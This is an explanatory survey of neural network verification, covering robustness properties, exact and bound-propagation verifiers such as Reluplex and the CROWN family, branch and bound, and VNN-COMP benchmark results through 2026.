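# Neural network verification in 2025: image classifiers, transformers, multimodal systems and large language models

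## What a neural network verifier proves

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a neural network behaves on every input in a chosen set. A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a statement about it, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of a given photograph. The verifier tries either to prove the statement or to find an input for which it is false. Researchers first applied the method to small networks that act as controllers, such as those that advise pilots, and later to image classifiers and parts of language-processing systems.

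The networks that verifiers can handle are still far smaller than the ones the public knows. In 2025 the field's yearly competition, VNN-COMP, included two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same general design as a language model. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives their size as 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models have billions. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models with 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion for its V4 Pro model, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The smallest of these language models is about 79,000 times the size of the larger vision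 transformer, and Kimi K3 is about 37 million times its size.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty. The same competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems only a single pixel may vary. A proof's difficulty depends on the network's size, the kinds of operation it uses and how much the input may vary.

### The network as a function

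To a verifier, a network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The function consists of layers, and each layer performs two steps, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write as

z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i).

A layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the result. The most common choice of σ is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters.

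The competition's sentence-classification benchmark uses small networks. Each takes 30 numbers, passes them through one layer of 128 ReLUs and outputs two scores, one per class. The first layer has 30 × 128 weights and 128 offsets, and the output layer has 128 × 2 weights and 2 offsets, for a total of 4,226 parameters.

Those 30 numbers are an embedding, the vector a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have embeddings close together. In this benchmark, a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, supplies the embeddings, and any proof covers only the small classifier that comes after it.

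A transformer also has attention layers, which weight each part of the input by its computed relevance to the others. The parts are words or pieces of words in a language model, and square patches of the image in a vision transformer.

### The verification problem

Let f be the function that the network computes, X a set of allowed inputs, and ψ (psi) a condition on the output. The verification problem, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state it, is to decide whether

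for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

X and ψ together make up the property, or specification. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, a network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. It takes five measurements, including the distance and angle to another aircraft, and picks one of five advisories. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the property that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards its own. Here X is a range for each of the five measurements, and ψ excludes one of the five advisories.

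A verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false, or shows that none exists. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example. The function is f(x) = x, the inputs are all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is allowed and gives 0.99, so the property is false.

Because of this reversal, a file in VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, describes a counterexample, a convention that confuses newcomers. The answer "sat" (satisfiable) means that some input fits the description, so the property is refuted. "Unsat" means that no input fits it, so the property is proved. The format accepts only queries of this kind, and Cordeiro and colleagues criticize it for making users negate their property by hand. A user who forgot to do so for an image classifier would be asking whether at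 least one nearby image gets the right label, and "sat" would be nearly useless. The first version of VNN-LIB also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical question. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies one, defining a query as the question of whether some assignment of inputs makes every assertion in the file true.

### Local robustness for one image

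Most verification work on image classifiers concerns a single property, local robustness. A classifier is locally robust around an input if its answer stays the same for every input within a set distance, epsilon (ε), of it. The vision transformers of 2025 had to satisfy this property with ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

A photograph of a ship from that collection has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The set X contains every image in which each of the 3,072 values differs from the original by at most one step, a change no viewer would notice.

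The network outputs ten scores and its answer is the class with the highest. The condition ψ is that the score for "ship" exceeds each of the other nine:

y_ship > y_j for every other class j.

A verifier can prove that the network classifies every image in X as "ship" by showing that y_ship − y_j is positive over all of X for each of the nine other classes j. A counterexample is an image in X for which another class scores at least as high as "ship". The VNN-LIB file for this problem gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 3,072 inputs and states the condition for a counterexample, which is that at least one of the nine other scores equals or exceeds the score for "ship".

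Testing every image in X is impractical. If each value can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, X contains 3^3072 storable images, a number with 1,466 digits (somewhat fewer if some values are already 0 or 255). X also includes all the fractional values in between, so the full set is even larger.

A proof of this property covers only one photograph and one ε. It does not establish the property for another photograph, for a tolerance of 2/255 or for a ship in fog. Nor does it necessarily mean that the label is right. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the reference label as the network's own prediction on the original image, so a classifier that labels this ship a truck throughout X would count as robust.

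### What each answer entitles a user to conclude

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop with "unknown". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines completeness similarly.

An example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how a sound method can fail to prove a true property. Two inputs, x1 and x2, each range from −1 to 1. A first layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, and the output is z = y1 + y2. The x2 terms cancel, so z = 2·x1 and never exceeds 2. Suppose a verifier keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. It computes that y1 and y2 both lie between −2 and 2, treats them as independent and gets a range of −4 to 4 for z. That range contains every possible output but is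 twice as wide as the true range. If the property is "z is less than 3", the verifier cannot prove it and must return "unknown".

A complete verifier would go on to split the problem into cases until it had a definite answer. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes exact methods as sound and complete but unable to handle large networks, and approximate methods as efficient and sound but prone to false alarms. Completeness also assumes unlimited time, but every problem in the competition has a time limit, such as 100 seconds per image for the vision transformers. A complete verifier that reaches the limit leaves the problem undecided, as an incomplete one can.

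| Answer | What the verifier has found | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | No input in X breaks the property | The property holds on all of X, if the verifier is sound |
| sat | A particular input that breaks the property | The property is false |
| unknown | Bounds too loose to decide | Nothing either way |
| timeout | No answer within the limit | Nothing either way, though more time might settle it |

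A "sat" answer is easier to trust than an "unsat" one because anyone can run the network on the returned input and check the output. When tools disagree, the competition's organisers accept "sat" only if it comes with a counterexample that works. An "unsat" answer has no such quick check, and it usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the same network on real hardware, where the order of additions can change the result.

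Definitions of completeness vary between papers. Szász and colleagues call a method complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete by this definition, but not sound.

### Testing, attack and other uses of the word

Testing means running the network on particular inputs and checking the outputs. Developers measure accuracy this way. For example, the two vision transformers classified 59.78 and 62.21 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. But each test covers only one input, and Liu and colleagues note that the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite. A network can therefore pass a million tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

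An adversarial attack searches for failures more purposefully. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an image in the allowed set and changes it step by step in the direction that most reduces the lead of the correct class, returning to the set whenever a step leaves it. A successful attack disproves robustness by producing a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, includes only images on which PGD failed from 1,000 starting points, with 100 steps from each. Those failures are strong evidence that the network is robust on these images, but not proof.

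*SoundnessBench* (2024), a test set for verifiers, shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Every problem in the version used in the 2025 competition has a counterexample, and the designers made some of these counterexamples hard for PGD to find. A tool that answers "unsat" on any of these problems probably has a bug. SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, uses sampling and local search and can answer "unsat" without a proof. Its developer describes such an answer as "high-confidence but unsound".

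People who build language models also use "verification" to mean having a second model, or the same model in a second pass, check whether an answer is correct. This can catch many mistakes, but it is not a proof. The checking model can itself be wrong, and each check covers only one answer, so it establishes nothing about the answers to other prompts.

### What stands in the way of larger models

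Several obstacles make a network of a trillion parameters harder to verify than one of 76,000. Every ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how splitting on these ReLUs produces a search tree that grows exponentially. Verifiers avoid some of the splitting by computing approximate bounds, but *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that approximation error can leave those bounds too loose to prove a true property. Memory is also a limit, because the bounds take up space on top of the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 gigabytes for a network whose weights occupy about four.

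Language models add further difficulties. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes it harder to bound than a ReLU, so the designers of the vision transformer benchmark reduced the number of layers and attention heads. Text is discrete, so no sentence is 1/255 away from another, and a proof about a region of embeddings covers many points that correspond to no sentence. Finally, nobody has written down a condition ψ that captures when an answer is honest or harmless. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that even for simpler networks, there is in most cases no precise mathematical definition of the inputs the network will receive in use.

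## 2017 to 2021: from exact solvers to bound propagation

In 2017 the leading verifiers treated every ReLU exactly, and one proof about a network of 300 neurons could take two days. By 2021 the fastest tools computed approximate bounds first and split a problem into exact cases only where the bounds left it undecided. A very small network is enough to show both approaches. It takes the two sums from the example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin and puts a ReLU after each:

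y1 = x1 + x2
y2 = x1 − x2
f = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2)

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is f < 2.5. The property is true because the maximum of f is 2.

### How a ReLU becomes two cases

A ReLU is active when its input is zero or more and inactive when its input is negative. It is linear in either state, so fixing the state of every ReLU makes the whole network linear. In the small network, f equals 2·x1 if both neurons are active, x1 + x2 if only the first is, x1 − x2 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. None of these four formulas exceeds 2 on the allowed inputs, which proves the property.

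In a larger network, each case also has conditions, such as "y1 is at least 0", that limit the inputs it covers. These conditions are linear too, so a verifier can settle each case by linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints. But the number of cases can reach 2^n for n unstable neurons, meaning neurons whose input can be either positive or negative, while stable neurons add no cases. If x1 ranged only from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5, neither sum could be negative, so both neurons would be stable and there would be only one case.

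*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was designed to avoid most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear programs. The algorithm represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, its input and its output, and lets pairs temporarily violate the rule output = max(0, input). At each step it corrects either a variable that is outside its limits or a pair that violates the rule. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after correcting the same pair five times.

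The example in the Reluplex paper has one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds the two. The goal is to find an input between 0 and 1 whose output lies between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, which puts the output below its range, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5. To keep the addition correct, it also raises the first neuron's outgoing value to 0.5. That neuron's incoming value is still zero, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, which requires raising x to 0.5 too. All the constraints now hold, so the search ends without splitting any ReLU into cases.

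### ACAS Xu as the first real test

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had first built it as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Earlier dedicated verifiers had only handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

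The team checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The table lists the seven that they describe in words. The times are totals over the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Situation | Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
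| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | Refuted on 35 networks, proved on 1 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (first version) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (second version) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Always "strong right" | Proved on 1 network | 5 hours |
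| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | none |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted on 1 network | 11 hours |

The last of these refutations exposed a real fault. The network did not match the lookup table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested. The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away.

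Reluplex's longest successful run on a single network took just over 50 hours and made 548,496 splits. In principle, the network's 300 ReLUs allow 2^300 cases. Reluplex skipped almost all of them, partly because each split tightens the bounds on other neurons. The team often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed the state of all the rest.

Running time also depended heavily on the size of the input set, because a larger set lets more neurons change state. In a separate local robustness test, checking one point took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

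General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight easier queries with a limit of four hours each, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, only the five that timed out needed case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that the exponential worst case reflects the difficulty of the problem and not just a weakness of their algorithm, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A method that could verify every such network quickly would also give a fast method for many other problems for which nobody has found one. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that all of its three-part clauses are true.

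Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show the translation on this formula:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A network can compute "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with parts p, q and r it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one part is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The output neuron adds up the three clauses, so it reaches 3 exactly when the formula is true. With only X1 and X2 true, every clause gives 1 and the output is 3. With all four variables false, the first clause gives 0 and the output is 2. A verifier that has to prove "the output never reaches 3" must therefore either find values that satisfy the formula or establish that there are none.

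The translation needs one more part, because a network accepts every number between 0 and 1 as well as the two ends. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit for each input x,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

with ε a very small number, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs near 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange point out that every input between 0 and 1 passes: at x = 0.5 both terms are zero. They replace the circuit with

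ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero at 0 and at 1 and nowhere else.

They found a gap in the other half of the proof too. A problem belongs to the class NP only if a proposed solution is quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input and run the network on it, but did not show that such an input could always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every ReLU. Each guess leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Verification therefore also takes polynomial time for any family of networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Without that limit, the ReLUs make verification NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and offsets take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

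The theorem concerns the hardest network to verify at each size. A trained image classifier may be easier, because it wasn't constructed to encode a logic problem and most of its neurons may be stable for the inputs in question.

### Mixed-integer encodings

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, relied on exactly that. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a ReLU has input z and output r, and that z lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If the neuron is unstable, the encoding adds a switch a and five conditions:

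r ≥ z
r ≥ 0
r ≤ z − l(1 − a)
r ≤ u·a
a is 0 or 1

When a = 1, the first and third conditions force r = z, and when a = 0, the second and fourth force r = 0. A stable neuron needs no switch, so how hard the program is to solve depends on how many neurons the verifier can show to be stable beforehand.

Tjeng and colleagues first computed the limits with interval arithmetic, because it takes little computation, and stopped there if it showed that z could not change sign. Otherwise they solved linear programs to get tighter limits. They computed all limits over the small region around the image being checked, whereas earlier mixed-integer verifiers had used the full range of possible images. On one handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small changes, the average problem took 3.5 seconds, and in at least half of the problems the solver needed no search. When they computed the limits over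 the full range instead, the average rose to 58 seconds.

Their tool was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer. It also verified properties of image networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier and a tolerance of 0.1, it settled every test image, finding a counterexample for 4.38 per cent and a proof for the rest. The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to verification time, since ACAS Xu networks with only 300 ReLUs could take days. Several of the ACAS Xu properties cover broad ranges of distance, angle and speed, while each image problem covers a small range of pixel values around one image.

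### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Both exact methods rely on linear-programming solvers, which are hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Bound propagation uses mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly.

Its simplest form uses intervals. For a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the limits on the outputs are

lower = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b
upper = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b,

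where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A positive weight gives its smallest result at the input's lower limit and a negative weight at the upper limit. In the small network y1 and y2 each lie between −2 and 2, each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and f is at most 4. That is too loose to prove f < 2.5.

CROWN, a method that appeared in 2018, uses straight lines in place of constants. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u it places the ReLU between two lines:

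α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines and then each z with its formula in terms of the previous layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. For an upper bound, it does the reverse.

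Both neurons in the small network have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5·z + 1. Substituting gives

f ≤ (0.5·y1 + 1) + (0.5·y2 + 1) = 0.5(y1 + y2) + 2 = x1 + 2.

CROWN keeps y1 and y2 as formulas in x1 and x2, so the x2 terms cancel, as they do in the true function. Since x1 is at most 1, f is at most 3. This bound is tighter than the earlier bound of 4 but still above 2.5.

A linear program does no better here. Letting the switch a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear program that confines each ReLU's input and output to a triangle. The two pieces of the ReLU form two sides, and CROWN's upper line forms the third. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, each ReLU outputs 1, but the triangle allows 1.5, so the sum can still reach 3 in the linear program.

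### Choosing the slope

CROWN leaves the slope α free, and α-CROWN, a refinement that followed, searches for the best value. The slope makes no difference to the bound of 3, which uses only upper lines, but it matters wherever a lower line enters. Take

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·x, with x between −1 and 1.

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives g(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)·x, and the minimum of the right-hand side is −|α − 0.5|. A slope of 0 or 1 therefore gives a lower bound of −0.5. A slope of 0.5 gives 0, which is exact because g(x) = |x|/2 has a minimum of 0.

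In a large network, each unstable neuron has its own slope, and there are too many to choose by hand. α-CROWN adjusts them together, using gradient ascent to improve the bound step by step, much as training improves a network. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any step and remain sound.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds loosen quickly because they ignore how each layer's inputs depend on one another. Suppose a network with no ReLUs takes two inputs between −1 and 1, and each of its ten layers computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 from the previous layer's values. Every two layers double the original inputs, so ten layers multiply them by 32, and the outputs lie between −32 and 32. The interval bounds, however, double at every layer and end at −1,024 and 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that after k layers the width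 grows roughly as ρ^k, where ρ is the spectral radius of the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. In this example ρ is 2.

CROWN would be exact on those ten layers, since it follows linear steps without error. Its losses come from unstable ReLUs. At z = 0 the upper line lies above the true value by

−u·l/(u − l),

which is 1 for limits of −2 and 2 and 2 for limits of −4 and 4. So a loose range in one layer makes the relaxation looser, and that in turn widens the ranges in the next layer. A wider range may also include zero where the true range does not, and the verifier then has to treat a stable neuron as unstable. Tjeng and colleagues met the same effect in their mixed-integer encoding, where it adds switches in the later layers.

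Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval limits for neurons inside certain blocks of a network to divide the work between two GPUs, then compared the final bounds with those from ordinary CROWN. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, where no ReLU fell inside a block, the two sets of bounds agreed to about seven decimal places. With four layers the lower bounds differed by up to 5.64, and with six layers by up to 792. All the bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose would rarely prove anything.

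### Branch and bound

When the bounds for the whole problem are too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two, one half for each state of an unstable neuron, and bounds each half separately. It keeps splitting the halves that remain undecided. Mixed-integer solvers search in a similar way. The change after 2017 was in how verifiers bound each part.

| Part of the problem | Upper bound on f as a formula | Value | Outcome |
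|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x1 + 2 | 3 | Split y1 |
| y1 inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| y1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | Split y2 |
| y1 active, y2 active | 2·x1 | 2 | Proved |
| y1 active, y2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | Proved |

The search ends with three final parts, or leaves, instead of the exact method's four cases, because the bound settled the half with y1 inactive without splitting on y2. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, settling one part early can remove an enormous number of cases. If the bounds never settle a part early, the search still visits all 2^n cases.

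The order of the splits also matters. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Another rule, filtered smart branching, computes actual bounds for BaBSR's few best candidates and picks the split with the best result.

### Carrying the splits into the bounds

CROWN can give loose bounds inside such a search. When the verifier splits y1 and takes the active half, CROWN replaces ReLU(y1) with y1 but still computes its bound over every input, including those where y1 is negative. This does no harm in the table, but it loosens the lower bound for the small network. With both neurons active, f equals 2·x1, so CROWN gives a lower bound of −2, the minimum of 2·x1 over the whole square. Both neurons can be active only if x1 is at least 0, so the true minimum for this part is 0.

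*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with Lagrange multipliers (dual variables), which turn a constraint into an extra term of the formula. The method subtracts β·z from the lower-bound formula for each neuron that the search has fixed as active and adds β·z for each neuron fixed as inactive, where z is the neuron's input and β is any non-negative number. Within the part under study, the extra term is never positive, so it cannot raise the formula, and the minimum is still a true lower bound. Outside that part, the term can raise the formula, which cancels the misleading low values there.

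For the part with both neurons active, the lower bound becomes the minimum over the whole square of

2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With both multipliers at 0, the bound is CROWN's −2. With both at 0.5, the formula reduces to x1 and the bound is −1. With both at 1, all the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the exact answer. β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good values for the multipliers and the slopes α together. In a deeper network, it inserts the extra terms layer by layer during the backward pass.

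The multipliers also let the verifier detect parts that contain no inputs. Suppose the network had a third neuron with input x1 + 0.5, and the search reached the part where the first two neurons are active and the third is inactive. The first two require x1 to be at least 0 and the third requires it to be below −0.5, so the part is empty. Setting the first two multipliers to β and the third to 2β turns the formula into 2·x1 + β, whose minimum is β − 2. This minimum grows without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the part. CROWN alone cannot detect such contradictions, so a verifier that combines it with branch and bound is incomplete unless it also calls a linear-programming solver. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete.

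The β-CROWN paper also proves that, with the best slopes and multipliers and with the limits on hidden neurons held fixed, β-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits. It can give a tighter bound than the linear program because it can also tighten those limits, which the linear program takes as fixed.

### What the GPU contributed

All of these steps are matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many parts at once. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on three small CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with 100 properties for each and a limit of one hour per property. These are the averages for the classifier they call "Base", partly from their own runs and partly from the other teams' reports.

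| Method | Time per property | Parts examined | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs with BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN-style bounds on a GPU, without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN with filtered smart branching | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The last method examined about 200 times as many parts as the method that used linear programs, in a twentieth of the time. The gap is probably larger than the averages suggest, since a run that reached the one-hour limit counts as one hour however long it would have taken. Faster processing of each part does not explain all of the improvement, since filtered smart branching halved the time while examining fewer than half as many parts as BaBSR.

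Exact methods remained in use. On small digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues spent 80 per cent of the time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened the bounds on hidden neurons, and the rest on β-CROWN. For a network with five layers of 200 neurons, the combination proved 77.4 per cent of the test images robust, while attacks showed that at most 90.1 per cent could be robust. With eight layers of the same width, the figures were 73.5 and 91.1 per cent. The share of images left undecided thus rose from about 13 to about 18 per cent in the deeper network. This fits the account of loosening bounds, although two networks are weak evidence for a trend.

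α,β-CROWN, the tool built on these algorithms, won VNN-COMP in 2021 and in every year through 2025. Some of its rivals describe the possible values of a layer with other shapes, such as zonotopes and star sets, or learn from failed cases as logic solvers do, but branch and bound is common among them too.

### ACAS Xu eight years later

The aircraft networks are still a benchmark in the competition, and all seven tools in the 2025 results attempted them. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the time limits for the problems in one benchmark could total at most six hours. In 2017, Reluplex needed about ten days for the properties it decided, and eight times the six-hour limit for the hardest one alone. The comparison is rough, because the hardware has changed and a time limit doesn't show how many problems a tool solved within it.

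Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. This also works on the small network. CROWN's upper bound on f is 1.33 when x1 is between −1 and 0, 1.8 when it is between 0 and 0.5, and 2.4 when it is between 0.5 and 1. All three bounds are below 2.5, so splitting the range of x1 into three pieces proves the property without fixing the state of any ReLU. Narrower input ranges give narrower bounds on every neuron, which tightens the relaxation.

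PyRAT, which came third in 2025, splits inputs in this way on smaller networks, and CORA, which came fourth, splits both inputs and neurons. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five input ranges once produces 32 boxes. Doing the same to the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph would produce 2^3072 boxes, so the gains on ACAS Xu overstate verifiers' progress on images.

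## How large an image classifier can be verified, 2021 to 2026

Splitting the input ranges works for five inputs but not for thousands, so progress on image classifiers has depended on tighter bounds and better choices of which neuron to split. Three benchmarks from the 2022 competition, all reused in 2026, show this progress. CIFAR-100 has two networks that sort small colour photographs into 100 classes, TinyImageNet has one that sorts slightly larger photographs into 200, and VGGNet16 is a classifier for full-size photographs. The sizes below come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the instance counts come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

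| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Values that may vary | Instances | Time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 3,072 | All | 200 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | All | 200 | 100 s |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From a single pixel to all | 18 | 20 min on average |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. They have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and the largest is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design. In 2022 most tools could prove little about them. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists instances that only one tool proved, each in a little over half a minute.

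In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) measured the progress since 2021. They ran β-CROWN and their improved version of it on the same hardware and counted the properties each one proved. The improved version became part of α,β-CROWN for the 2025 competition. The CIFAR-10 ResNet in the table is a benchmark from the 2021 competition.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Best version in 2025 | Most that could be proved |
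|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 144 | 157 |

The last column is below 200 for the two larger benchmarks because some of their instances have counterexamples. For CIFAR-100 the difference is 32 instances, or 16 per cent, close to the roughly 18 per cent that the designers say they kept to catch unsound tools. After four years of better algorithms, the newer version proved less than half of the instances that β-CROWN left open: 24 per cent on CIFAR-100, 33 per cent on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 41 per cent on TinyImageNet.

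### Solved instances and verified accuracy

To make the CIFAR-100 benchmark harder, its designers removed every image on which plain CROWN already succeeds, then drew 100 images per network from the rest. They prepared TinyImageNet in a similar way. A score on these benchmarks, such as 131 out of 200 on CIFAR-100, is therefore different from verified accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust.

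Two imaginary networks show how far apart the two measures can be:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong label | 400 | 400 |
| Proved by plain CROWN, so left out | 350 | 450 |
| Left for the benchmark | 250 | 150 |
| Proved by a stronger verifier | 150 | 60 |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 40% |
| Verified accuracy | 50% | 51% |

Network B has slightly more proofs in total but a much lower benchmark score, because the benchmark excludes its easy images. Zhou and colleagues report 65.5 per cent for CIFAR-100 and 72.0 per cent for TinyImageNet in a table of verified accuracy, but these figures are shares of the filtered instances, 131 and 144 out of 200.

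The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a tool that helps show when a benchmark needs such filtering. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting anything. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, suggests that a benchmark has little value for measuring further progress if these steps are nearly always enough.

### Why the parameter count misleads

A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and one offset. On a 32 × 32 image, those 28 parameters produce 1,024 outputs, each with its own ReLU. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million parameters, about 600,000 times as many, but only four times as many ReLUs. Because the search splits on ReLUs, the fully connected layer isn't 600,000 times harder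 to verify.

How many of those ReLUs are unstable depends on the input set. In the first layer the rule is exact. Suppose a neuron's input has the value v on the original image. If each input value may change by up to ε, the neuron is unstable when

|v| < ε × (sum of |w| over the inputs that may vary).

For example, a neuron with v = 0.06 whose weights have absolute values that add up to 10 is stable at ε = 1/255, where the right-hand side is 0.039, but unstable at ε = 2/255, where it is 0.078. In deeper layers, the ranges also depend on the relaxation, so the effect of a larger ε accumulates.

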